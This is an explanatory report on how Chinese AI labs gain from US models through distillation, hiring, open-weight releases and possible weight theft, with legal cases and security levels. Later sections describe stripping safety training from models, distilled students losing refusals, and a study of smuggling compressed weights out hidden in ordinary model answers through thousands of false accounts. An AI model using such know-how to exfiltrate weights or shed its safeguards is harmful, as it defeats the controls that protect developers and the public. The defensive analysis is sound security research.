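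Surpassing a particular teacher is also easier than leading the field. A copier has to wait until the teacher is available, collect its answers, train on them and release the result. By then, the teacher's developer may have a newer model. MiniMax could switch to collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release, but it still had to train its own model on them.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation

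US officials credit distillation with the largest role. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also wrote that the labs had achieved "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, though they give no figures for either in the executive summary.

Anthropic also argues that people who don't know about the distillation campaigns see Chinese labs advancing quickly and wrongly conclude that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have failed. Anthropic has long supported these export controls, so the argument suits its policy position. The argument may still be correct, but it depends on distillation having contributed a lot to those advances, which is disputed.

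Lambert writes in Interconnects that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese labs' training, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months. He also thinks the labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer to American ones than they are. If so, part of the progress credited to distillation may not exist. Toner and Beren also doubt that distillation is the main reason for the labs' success.

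Lambert thinks distillation helps much more in some cases than in others, and describes its benefits as "very jagged". A lab with no training pipeline of its own for a skill can improve massively by quickly distilling data from the model that is best at it. His example is Claude's skill as an agent, which no other model quite matched in February 2026. He expected that advantage to shrink within months, as had already happened in mathematics, where a lab can now choose among many good models to distill from.

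He also thinks that distillation saves more than a little money. For a lab that cannot get enough chips, buying answers is a way to use someone else's computing power, and he considers it far easier to get access to a banned API than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A lab could save a great deal of time and money through distillation, as the agencies say, and still get most of its model's ability from its own pretraining and RL, as Lambert and Beren think.

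Distillation's contribution is better measured by how much later the same lab would have reached the same result without the rival's answers. If a model took twelve months and would otherwise have taken fifteen, distillation saved three months, whatever fraction of the training text it supplied. Asking what share of the model came from distillation may not make sense. In DeepSeek's experiment, the same examples produced a far higher score in the larger student than in the smaller one. The examples and the student's earlier training were both necessary, and dividing the credit between them is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length.

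Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it might have learned something about how much capability carried over. But comparing MiniMax's models from before and after the campaign would not have isolated the effect of distillation, because a lab usually changes its data, design and computing at the same time. Isolating it would require training the model again without Claude's answers, which only MiniMax could do.

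### What DeepSeek's small number of exchanges shows

A common argument that distillation plays a minor role is that Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In Interconnects, Lambert expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4, or on whichever model they were meant for.

The exchanges probably came to fewer than 4 billion tokens, while developers pretrain large models on trillions. DeepSeek therefore cannot have got the general knowledge in its models from this campaign.

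The number is much less informative about particular skills. Muennighoff and his colleagues nearly doubled a student's score in competition mathematics with 1,000 well-chosen examples, and DeepSeek had 150 times as many exchanges. DeepSeek should not expect the same gain, because its models were stronger than that student and already good at mathematics. But a few thousand good examples could still noticeably improve its models at an unfamiliar task.

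Some of the exchanges also had Claude grade answers. A lab can train its own grading model on a small number of grades, then use it to grade many more answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained such a model on people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Lambert may be right that DeepSeek was only experimenting, but the total of 150,000 exchanges is not enough to tell, because Anthropic did not publish how many of them were grades.

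The count also covers only the exchanges that Anthropic detected and could connect to DeepSeek. Lambert himself notes that it is hard to know how much the labs used Claude undetected or used other American models. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of getting around its restrictions to extract reasoning traces before the release of R1, and the US agencies listed models from four American companies. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

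The small number of exchanges is a good reason to doubt that Claude was a major source for DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence that distillation was unimportant to DeepSeek. The number also can't be generalized to the other labs, because Anthropic attributed more than 80 times as many exchanges to MiniMax.

### The delays of November 2026

If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese labs should slow down when they lose access to it. On 26 November 2026, Reuters published the first account suggesting that this had happened to one of them. According to the version in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

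Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year. The same person said that new US limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, Chinese companies need a licence to access large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in data centres abroad. Many had used such data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them.

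Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with its plans said that this gap could stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. Because that forecast is about access to chips, it does not show that better defences against distillation have slowed Moonshot.

Anthropic announced its new defences on 12 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stronger protection for its reasoning, on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. Because these changes came so close together, a later slowdown at a lab could be due to a shortage of answers from rivals' models, a shortage of chips, or both.

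The two shortages also make each other worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that what a student can do depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much compute is available to train it. A lab that loses a rival's answers needs more chips to generate training data and run RL itself. A lab that loses chips would like to buy more answers, but better defences prevent that. Each restriction alone might cause a month's delay and both together might cause four, in which case there would be no correct way to divide the four months between them.

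Researchers could separate the effects of the restrictions if some labs faced only one of them. They could compare a lab that trains on chips inside China, and so keeps its computing power, with one that depends on data centres abroad but has always used open-weight models as teachers. They would still need to know how each lab trained its models, which companies rarely disclose.

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the chip rule only took effect on the 19th, so the rule probably did not cause the whole delay. This makes the source's explanation slightly more credible. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on, and projects that large often run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

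Z.AI also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. This suggests that Z.AI can still improve its models through its own engineering. Reuters' report is some evidence that distillation was helping Z.AI, but it relies on one anonymous person's account of one model and cannot show how much distillation helped.

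### Safeguards do not carry over

A copier that gains a model's skills does not automatically gain its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers or staff who ban accounts, are outside the model and so are not in the text a copier collects. The model's own refusals appear in that text only if the copier asks dangerous questions, and a lab that wants to copy programming skills has little reason to ask them or to train on the refusals.

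A student model can still learn dangerous skills from harmless requests. In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher worked on programming and defensive security, yet a student trained on its full reasoning traces became better at exploiting software flaws than one trained on summaries. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also concluded that large amounts of full reasoning, even from permitted work, can teach skills beyond that work. So filters that block dangerous requests to the teacher cannot fully control what a student learns from it.

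Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested how distillation affects refusals. Their teacher was Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model, which they treated as if it were available only through an API. They sent it 48,000 harmless medical questions and used a random 25,000 of the answers to train the student, Meta's Llama 3 8B. To reduce computation, they left the student's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. Training took 16 hours on one chip and cost about $12.

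Jahan and Sun then gave the teacher, the student and an untrained copy of Llama 3 the same 50 harmful requests, such as how to manipulate lab tests to hide drug use. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. They also ran a larger test with 5,000 model-generated harmful prompts.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 prompts) | Unsafe replies (50 prompts) | Unsafe replies (5,000 prompts) |
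|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after distillation (student) | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The student was the least safe of the three in both tests. More training data seemed to make it worse. Its share of unsafe replies rose from 76% with 5,000 examples to 86% with 10,000, but that difference is only five prompts out of 50.

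The labels for the teacher, Meditron, are inconsistent. It gave a real answer to only 7 of the 50 requests, yet Llama Guard marked 33 of its replies unsafe, so at least 26 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either the 66% unsafe rate is much too high or the 14% answer rate is much too low. The larger test uses the same automatic judge but many more prompts, so its gap of 16 to 18 percentage points is probably a better estimate than the 40-point rise in the small test.

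Jahan and Sun also conclude that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill, but their evidence for this is weak, much weaker than their evidence that the student became less safe. They compared the wording and meaning of the models' answers and did not report how the student did on medical exams. On one standard measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the student scored 0.42 against the teacher and the untrained Llama 3 scored 0.50, so by this measure the student had become less like its teacher. A second measure moved slightly the other way, from 0.32 to 0.35.

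It also lacks a comparison with a Llama 3 trained on human-written medical answers. Fine-tuning on harmless material from any source can weaken a model's refusals, so distillation itself may not be the cause. Either way, a developer that fine-tunes a model on a rival's useful answers and does no safety training afterwards should not expect the model to acquire the rival's caution.

However, a developer can add its own safeguards, and a Chinese lab may train its model to refuse some requests and not others. DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe answers to sensitive questions, so it was evidently willing to work on the kinds of caution it wanted. The safety of a distilled model depends heavily on these choices.

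Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. It cites Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, which it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Japan's AI Safety Institute has since found that Z.AI's openly released GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞. The increase makes good safeguards more important, but it does not show how much of the skill came from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but that does not establish how often Kimi K3 refuses dangerous requests.

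## Knowledge that moves with people, publications and open models

A copier can collect millions of a rival model's answers, but they don't reveal the mix of training data, the order of the training steps, or the ideas that the developer tried and abandoned. The people who trained the model know these things, and they sometimes publish them or take them to another job.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

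The algorithmic secrets that Toner describes include training recipes, which might specify how much code to include in pretraining, or when to stop fine-tuning and start RL. An outsider can guess some of this from a model's behaviour, but a failed experiment usually leaves no trace in the finished model. Experienced researchers also learn to judge which results from small experiments will hold up in a full-sized training run, and they may find that judgment hard to explain even to colleagues.

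Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making RL more stable. Exactly one of them works, and the lab can only find out which by testing each idea in a training run that costs $4 million and takes two weeks. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it needs (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 runs on average. A new employee from a rival that has already done these experiments could shorten the search:

| What the new employee knows | Average runs | Average cost | Average time |
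|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 5.5 | $22 million | 11 weeks |
| Three ideas that fail | 4 | $16 million | 8 weeks |
| A hunch that is right half the time | 3.5 | $14 million | 7 weeks |
| Which idea works | 1 | $4 million | 2 weeks |

Even a hunch or a few remembered failures save the lab millions of dollars. A lab with plenty of chips could test all ten ideas at once for $40 million, in which case the employee would save it money but no time. The idea may also work less well with the new lab's data and hardware, which would reduce the savings.

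### General skill and trade secrets

Employees may take their general skill and experience to a new employer, but not the old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses the secret through improper means.

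Taking a trade secret in memory instead of on a drive does not generally make it lawful to use. Knowledge of what fails can also be a trade secret. The official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work.

Knowing how to run RL is a skill, but knowing which of ten ideas worked on a former employer's unreleased model is probably a trade secret. A researcher's feeling that certain kinds of ideas rarely work is harder to classify, because it may come from a hundred experiments at several companies. Employers also tend to claim too much as trade secrets. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden lists proprietary training data, novel architecture choices and unpublished source code as possible trade secrets, but warns that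 courts may dismiss claims over information generally known in the field.

### Rules on where a researcher can go

An employer cannot easily check what a former employee tells new colleagues, so it may try to control where the employee works. A non-compete agreement bars someone from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters, has voided nearly all such agreements since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has applied wherever the employee signed the contract. A researcher can therefore leave one San Francisco lab and immediately join another, but must still keep the first lab's trade secrets.

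Employers elsewhere can use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned is paid through a notice period but does no work and may not join a rival. The practice is common in British finance. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid leave to keep some of its AI staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year.

Garden leave protects a secret by letting it go out of date. In the example above, the rival would need 11 weeks on average to find the right idea on its own, so a researcher who arrived after six months would probably have nothing to add on that question. Good judgement stays useful for longer, so garden leave does less to protect a lab against losing it.

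Some American courts also accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they can't avoid using the employer's secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court relied on the doctrine to uphold an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. California courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another California court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

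### xAI v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI tested these limits after a wave of staff left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It alleged that two of the eight people involved, one of them the early xAI engineer Xuechen Li, had copied source code and other confidential material. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claimed that Li had admitted the theft in writing. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

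xAI sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. A court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that this early success weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because it was hard to argue that the company had used Li's files when he had never worked there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. xAI had pointed out that several employees left at about the same time, spoke to the same recruiter over the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded files while negotiating job offers. Lin found that these facts did not plausibly show that OpenAI had acquired or used any secrets, or encouraged anyone to take them. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her as writing that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but they were not defendants.

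xAI's next complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) explains the theory: OpenAI was behind in RL techniques that Li understood, and it used the presentation to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed this complaint too, on 15 June 2026, without permission to amend it again. She ruled that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), and that employers would otherwise risk liability whenever they did so.

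The dismissal leaves open whether Li disclosed any secrets. A candidate can easily mention in an interview which of ten ideas worked, and the interviewer may not know that the answer is confidential. Lin's ruling protects an employer that asks ordinary questions, even if a candidate says too much, as long as nothing shows that the employer sought a secret or knew it was getting one.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July. The separate suit against Li was still active in June.

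### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he worked at Google. The documents covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He moved the documents to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

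Ding's lawyers described the documents as personal notes that helped him remember his work, according to The Wire China. They also argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That alone would not have cleared him, because copying trade secrets without permission is itself a federal crime if the copier intends to benefit someone other than the owner. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

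In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, which required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding intended to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

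Chhabria had already upheld the theft convictions in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up, Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). Each theft count had carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)).

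Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network. The sanctions covered five Chinese organisations, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

### What evidence separates hiring from theft

The two cases ended differently mainly because of whose conduct the evidence showed. Prosecutors had records of Ding's own uploads and promises to investors. xAI alleged that its employees took files, but it sued the company that recruited them. To win against a former employee's new employer, a company needs evidence of what that employer did, such as a recruiter's request for confidential files, a job offer that depended on them, or a product that contains the stolen material.

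Courts sometimes infer use from the product alone. Beck Reed Riden describes *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a dispute between two developers of self-driving cars. The new company, AllRide, demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, which WeRide's code would require. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the court let the case proceed because two programs allegedly had the same bugs.

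Evidence of this kind is harder to find in an AI model. A model's weights don't show which training recipe produced them or who suggested it. Labs also release improved models every few months, and a sudden improvement could come from distillation, a published paper or the lab's own work. A company can usually get a rival's internal records only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties must share evidence, and xAI's suit ended before that stage. Someone who remembers a useful sentence, rather than copying files, may leave no logs or other evidence for investigators to find.

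### Publications and open models

A lab can also learn from competitors by reading what they publish. Publishing a method ends its status as a trade secret, and other labs can use it unless a patent covers it. In 2022, for example, DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. It published the result, so other developers could apply it without repeating those runs.

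Chinese labs publish useful methods too. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described how it had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach the model to reason. Researchers elsewhere reproduced the basic effect in small models within weeks. DeepSeek also described two approaches it had failed to make work. But most papers report only successes, so a reader lacks much of what a departing researcher would know.

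An open-weight model gives a lab more to work with than a paper does. The lab can read the model's reasoning traces and calculate the probability of every token, and the developer can't cut off access to a copy the lab has downloaded. Many Western developers now start from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* cites a finding that 1% of new adaptations of open models were built on Alibaba's Qwen models in January 2024, and 69% by February 2026.

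### How Kimi helped to train Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American lab founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, used a Chinese model to help train its own. According to Sequoia Capital, the company pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Kimi's licence allowed this, but the usual terms for Claude or GPT would have forbidden the same use of their outputs.

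Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, and the US agencies say that American models helped to train Kimi K2, on which Moonshot built K2.5. If these claims are true, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originated in Claude or another closed American model. A Chinese lab could use false accounts to copy a skill from a closed model and then release it in a free model, which a Western company could use without breaking any rule. Anthropic's terms bind its own customers, not everyone who later downloads a model trained on Claude's outputs. Whether trade-secret law could reach those downloaders is a separate question.

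Nobody has publicly traced a particular skill along this whole route. Moonshot also did its own pretraining and RL, and Sequoia doesn't say how much Kimi's data improved Inkling. The example shows that a legal route exists, but not how much capability has moved along it.

Sequoia, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that Western developers have become dependent on China and wants American labs to sell training rights directly. It notes that Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no final policy. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops publishing, but it gradually falls behind newer models.

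### The case for letting knowledge move

The economic argument for letting knowledge move freely is that companies don't each have to solve the same problem. If ten labs searched separately for the one idea that works, and each needed 5.5 runs on average to find it, they would use 55 runs in total. If the first lab shared its answer, the other nine would need only one run each to apply it, for a total of 14.5. At $4 million a run, sharing would save $162 million.

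Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston by letting engineers take ideas to new companies. His explanation is plausible, but the two regions differed in many other ways.

Workers also benefit directly. Economists estimated that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, job changes rose by about 11% and the pay of new hires by about 4%. A researcher who can leave has more bargaining power and can quit a lab whose conduct they object to.

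One argument for restrictions is that, without them, each of the same ten labs has a reason to wait for another to do the search. The lab that searches first pays $22 million on average, while each of the others can expect to pay $4 million for the same result. Another is that employers may invest less in people who can leave at any time. The economist Evan Starr found in 2019 that workers in US states that enforced non-competes more strictly received more training but earned less.

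In AI, the incentive to wait seems fairly weak so far. The leading labs keep spending heavily on research even though most of them are in California, where their staff can join a competitor at once. A few months' lead is apparently worth the expense. Garden leave could extend that lead and would hurt workers less than an unpaid non-compete, but a year away from research is a long time in this field.

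National security is another reason for restrictions, since a government may care more about which country gets the results of research than about its total cost. Toner told the senators that state employment law may discourage labs from vetting and monitoring staff closely, and suggested that Congress consider removing such barriers. But she wants labs to identify the particular people who should not have access to sensitive secrets, and warned against broad anti-immigrant measures because foreign researchers contribute so much to American AI. Any researchers driven abroad by such measures would take their knowledge with them.

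## How stealing the weights differs

Someone who steals a rival's weights gets a finished model, while a lab that collects the rival's answers or hires its researchers still has to train its own.

### What the thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at its full ability on their own hardware, where the owner can't see the requests and has no account to close. In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which the flaw exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had taken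 the weights. If the contractors had copied them, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

A thief can also remove the safeguards. The filters that check requests aren't part of the weights, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a 2024 talk that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Retraining one of today's largest models would cost more, but still very little compared with building one.

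The thief could also train other models on the stolen model's outputs, with better access than an API gives. They could read the full reasoning traces and every token's probability, which an API mostly hides, and run as many queries as their hardware allows. So weight theft gives the thief everything a distiller could get from the same model.

Stealing the weights can give thieves a model that the company has not released. Outsiders cannot distil such a model because they cannot send it prompts. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, sees real value in stealing one if it speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to catch up.

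### What the thief still lacks

The weights reveal the model's design, but Banerjee thinks they reveal little else about how the company built it. He says a thief might be able to extract some secrets by questioning the model if the company trained it on its own internal documents. Banerjee also thinks that anyone who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets.

A thief who steals the weights without the method for producing them gets only one version of the model. When the owner releases a better one a few months later, the thief must break in again or improve the stolen model to keep up. A lab with a good research team could improve it, but a criminal group probably couldn't.

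A thief could run a stolen model privately with little equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A single server with eight chips of 180 gigabytes each has 1.44 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and run it on a small scale. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of such chips. Banerjee therefore doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. A public service would also be easy to identify. The developer could train its models to give a distinctive reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected service.

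### The two methods compared

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model | The skills that the copier's prompts cover, usually below the teacher's level |
| Speed | Ready to run once the copy is complete | Weeks or months of collecting and training |
| Cost | The break-in, then hardware to run the model | API or reseller fees, then the cost of training |
| Skill needed | Expert hacking or a willing insider | An experienced training team |
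| Chance of detection | Low if the hackers are very skilled | Higher, because the owner has a record of the requests |
| Ease of repetition | Each new model requires another theft | New accounts can replace banned ones |
| Legal status | A crime | Often a breach of contract, otherwise largely unsettled |
| Remedy | Prosecution or sanctions, but no way to switch off the copy | Closing accounts and hiding reasoning, but no way to recall the answers |

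The cost of a break-in is hard to estimate, but the price of a model's answers can be calculated from the number of tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, or between $48,000 and $144,000 with a reseller's discount of 70 to 90%. A distiller therefore spends most of its money building a student model good enough to learn from the answers.

Both weight theft and distillation can go unnoticed. Ladish says most attacks by state hackers are never detected, citing leaked US intelligence records that list many targets never mentioned in public reports. Distillation leaves evidence on the victim's own servers, but the victim has to recognise it among millions of ordinary requests.

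Distillation is much easier to repeat than stealing weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a US company blocks one. A second theft of weights may be harder, because the victim will probably tighten its security if it discovers the first. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, although he wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

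Both remedies are incomplete, but closing an account stops the copier from collecting more. A thief who publishes the weights makes the loss permanent, because developers lose control of weights once they are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### How much data each method takes

Suppose a copier collects 16 million exchanges, roughly the number Anthropic reported in February. Assume that each contains 2,000 tokens and that a token takes up about four bytes of text:

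16 million × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32 billion × 4 bytes = 128 billion bytes, or roughly 130 gigabytes

That is about an eighth the size of the one-terabyte model, but the result depends heavily on how long the exchanges are. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax between 0.6 and 1.6 terabytes of text. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to 1.2 terabytes even at 2,000 tokens each.

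File size is a poor guide to value, though. Much of what the weights encode, such as grammar, common facts and routine programming, is already in the copier's model, and the copier can aim its prompts at the skills that model lacks. The 1,000 reasoning traces that helped a student model solve 15 competition problems instead of 8 would fill only 40 megabytes, even at 10,000 tokens each.

A copier can also use an incomplete collection of answers. Half of them will still train a student, so a company that stops a distillation campaign halfway leaves the copier with much of the benefit. Stopping a weight theft halfway may leave the thief with almost nothing, because a model with half of its weights missing won't work.

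### Why a company can guard weights more tightly than answers

Customers need a model's answers but never its weights. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few well-protected servers and treat any attempt to move them as suspicious. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

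1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets, for example through mass phishing emails.
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. Most operations that the very best of those agencies treat as a top priority.

The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

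Limiting how much data can leave the servers is a useful defence. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours. Text answers need far less capacity per customer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about 3 terabytes in total. Their example model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. If the company capped outgoing data slightly above its normal traffic, the weights would take up more than a full day's customer traffic.

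The same limit would not stop distillation. Spread over three months, 130 gigabytes is about 1.4 gigabytes a day, or 0.05% of that traffic. The company can't block it by volume without also blocking the answers it sells.

### Smuggling the weights out through the answers

Brown and colleagues studied a hacker who has already reached the unencrypted weights but has to get them past such a limit. The hacker hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers and collects them through false accounts. The number of days this takes is:

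T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of one tenth, and compression to 1/32 of the original size. Their assumptions give these times:

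| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same text and image, and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The thief's chance of success also depends on how quickly the company notices. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2% to 83% with text alone. With images it would make little difference, because even the uncompressed theft would succeed 89% of the time. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, though, compression would raise the thief's chance with images from 31% to 96%.

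Some of these assumptions favor the thief. The fraudulent network that Anthropic described in February ran just over 20,000 accounts at once, about a tenth of the number assumed here. With 20,000 accounts, every duration in the table would be ten times as long.

The compression is also less certain than the table suggests. A model normally stores each weight in 8 or 16 bits. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a small codebook, then retrained the model to repair the damage. An attacker can afford this slow repair, whereas a company that compresses a model for everyday use usually wants to run it straight away. They tested the method on two Qwen models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

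- The model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 56.5% to 54.9% at 1.15 bits per weight, and to 48.4% at 0.58 bits.
- The model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight.

The larger model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, but its repair training used only 50 million tokens instead of 1 billion, so more training might have restored more of its ability. Brown and colleagues think that large models may be easier to compress, because the team shrank Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per weight while keeping the weights close to their original values. But they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Compressing to 1/32 leaves half a bit per weight, slightly less than in any of the Qwen tests. Brown and colleagues also compressed some smaller Pythia models and report that performance declined gradually even below that level,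 but they measured performance by how well the models predicted text, which is a looser guide to usefulness than an exam score.

Their results still suggest a practical defence. If a company generates images and audio on separate servers, the servers that hold the language model's weights only need to send text, which would limit a thief to the slowest case in the table.

Other defences help less, or help only after a theft. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Brown and colleagues had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy, which could help prove a theft. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short period of further training, though they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

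None of these limits on outgoing data would stop an employee who carries the weights out on a portable drive. A company has to prevent that by restricting who can access the weights and which devices those people can connect.

### How secure the leading labs are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. At that level, a company can keep out most criminals but not a determined government. The newspaper cited security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

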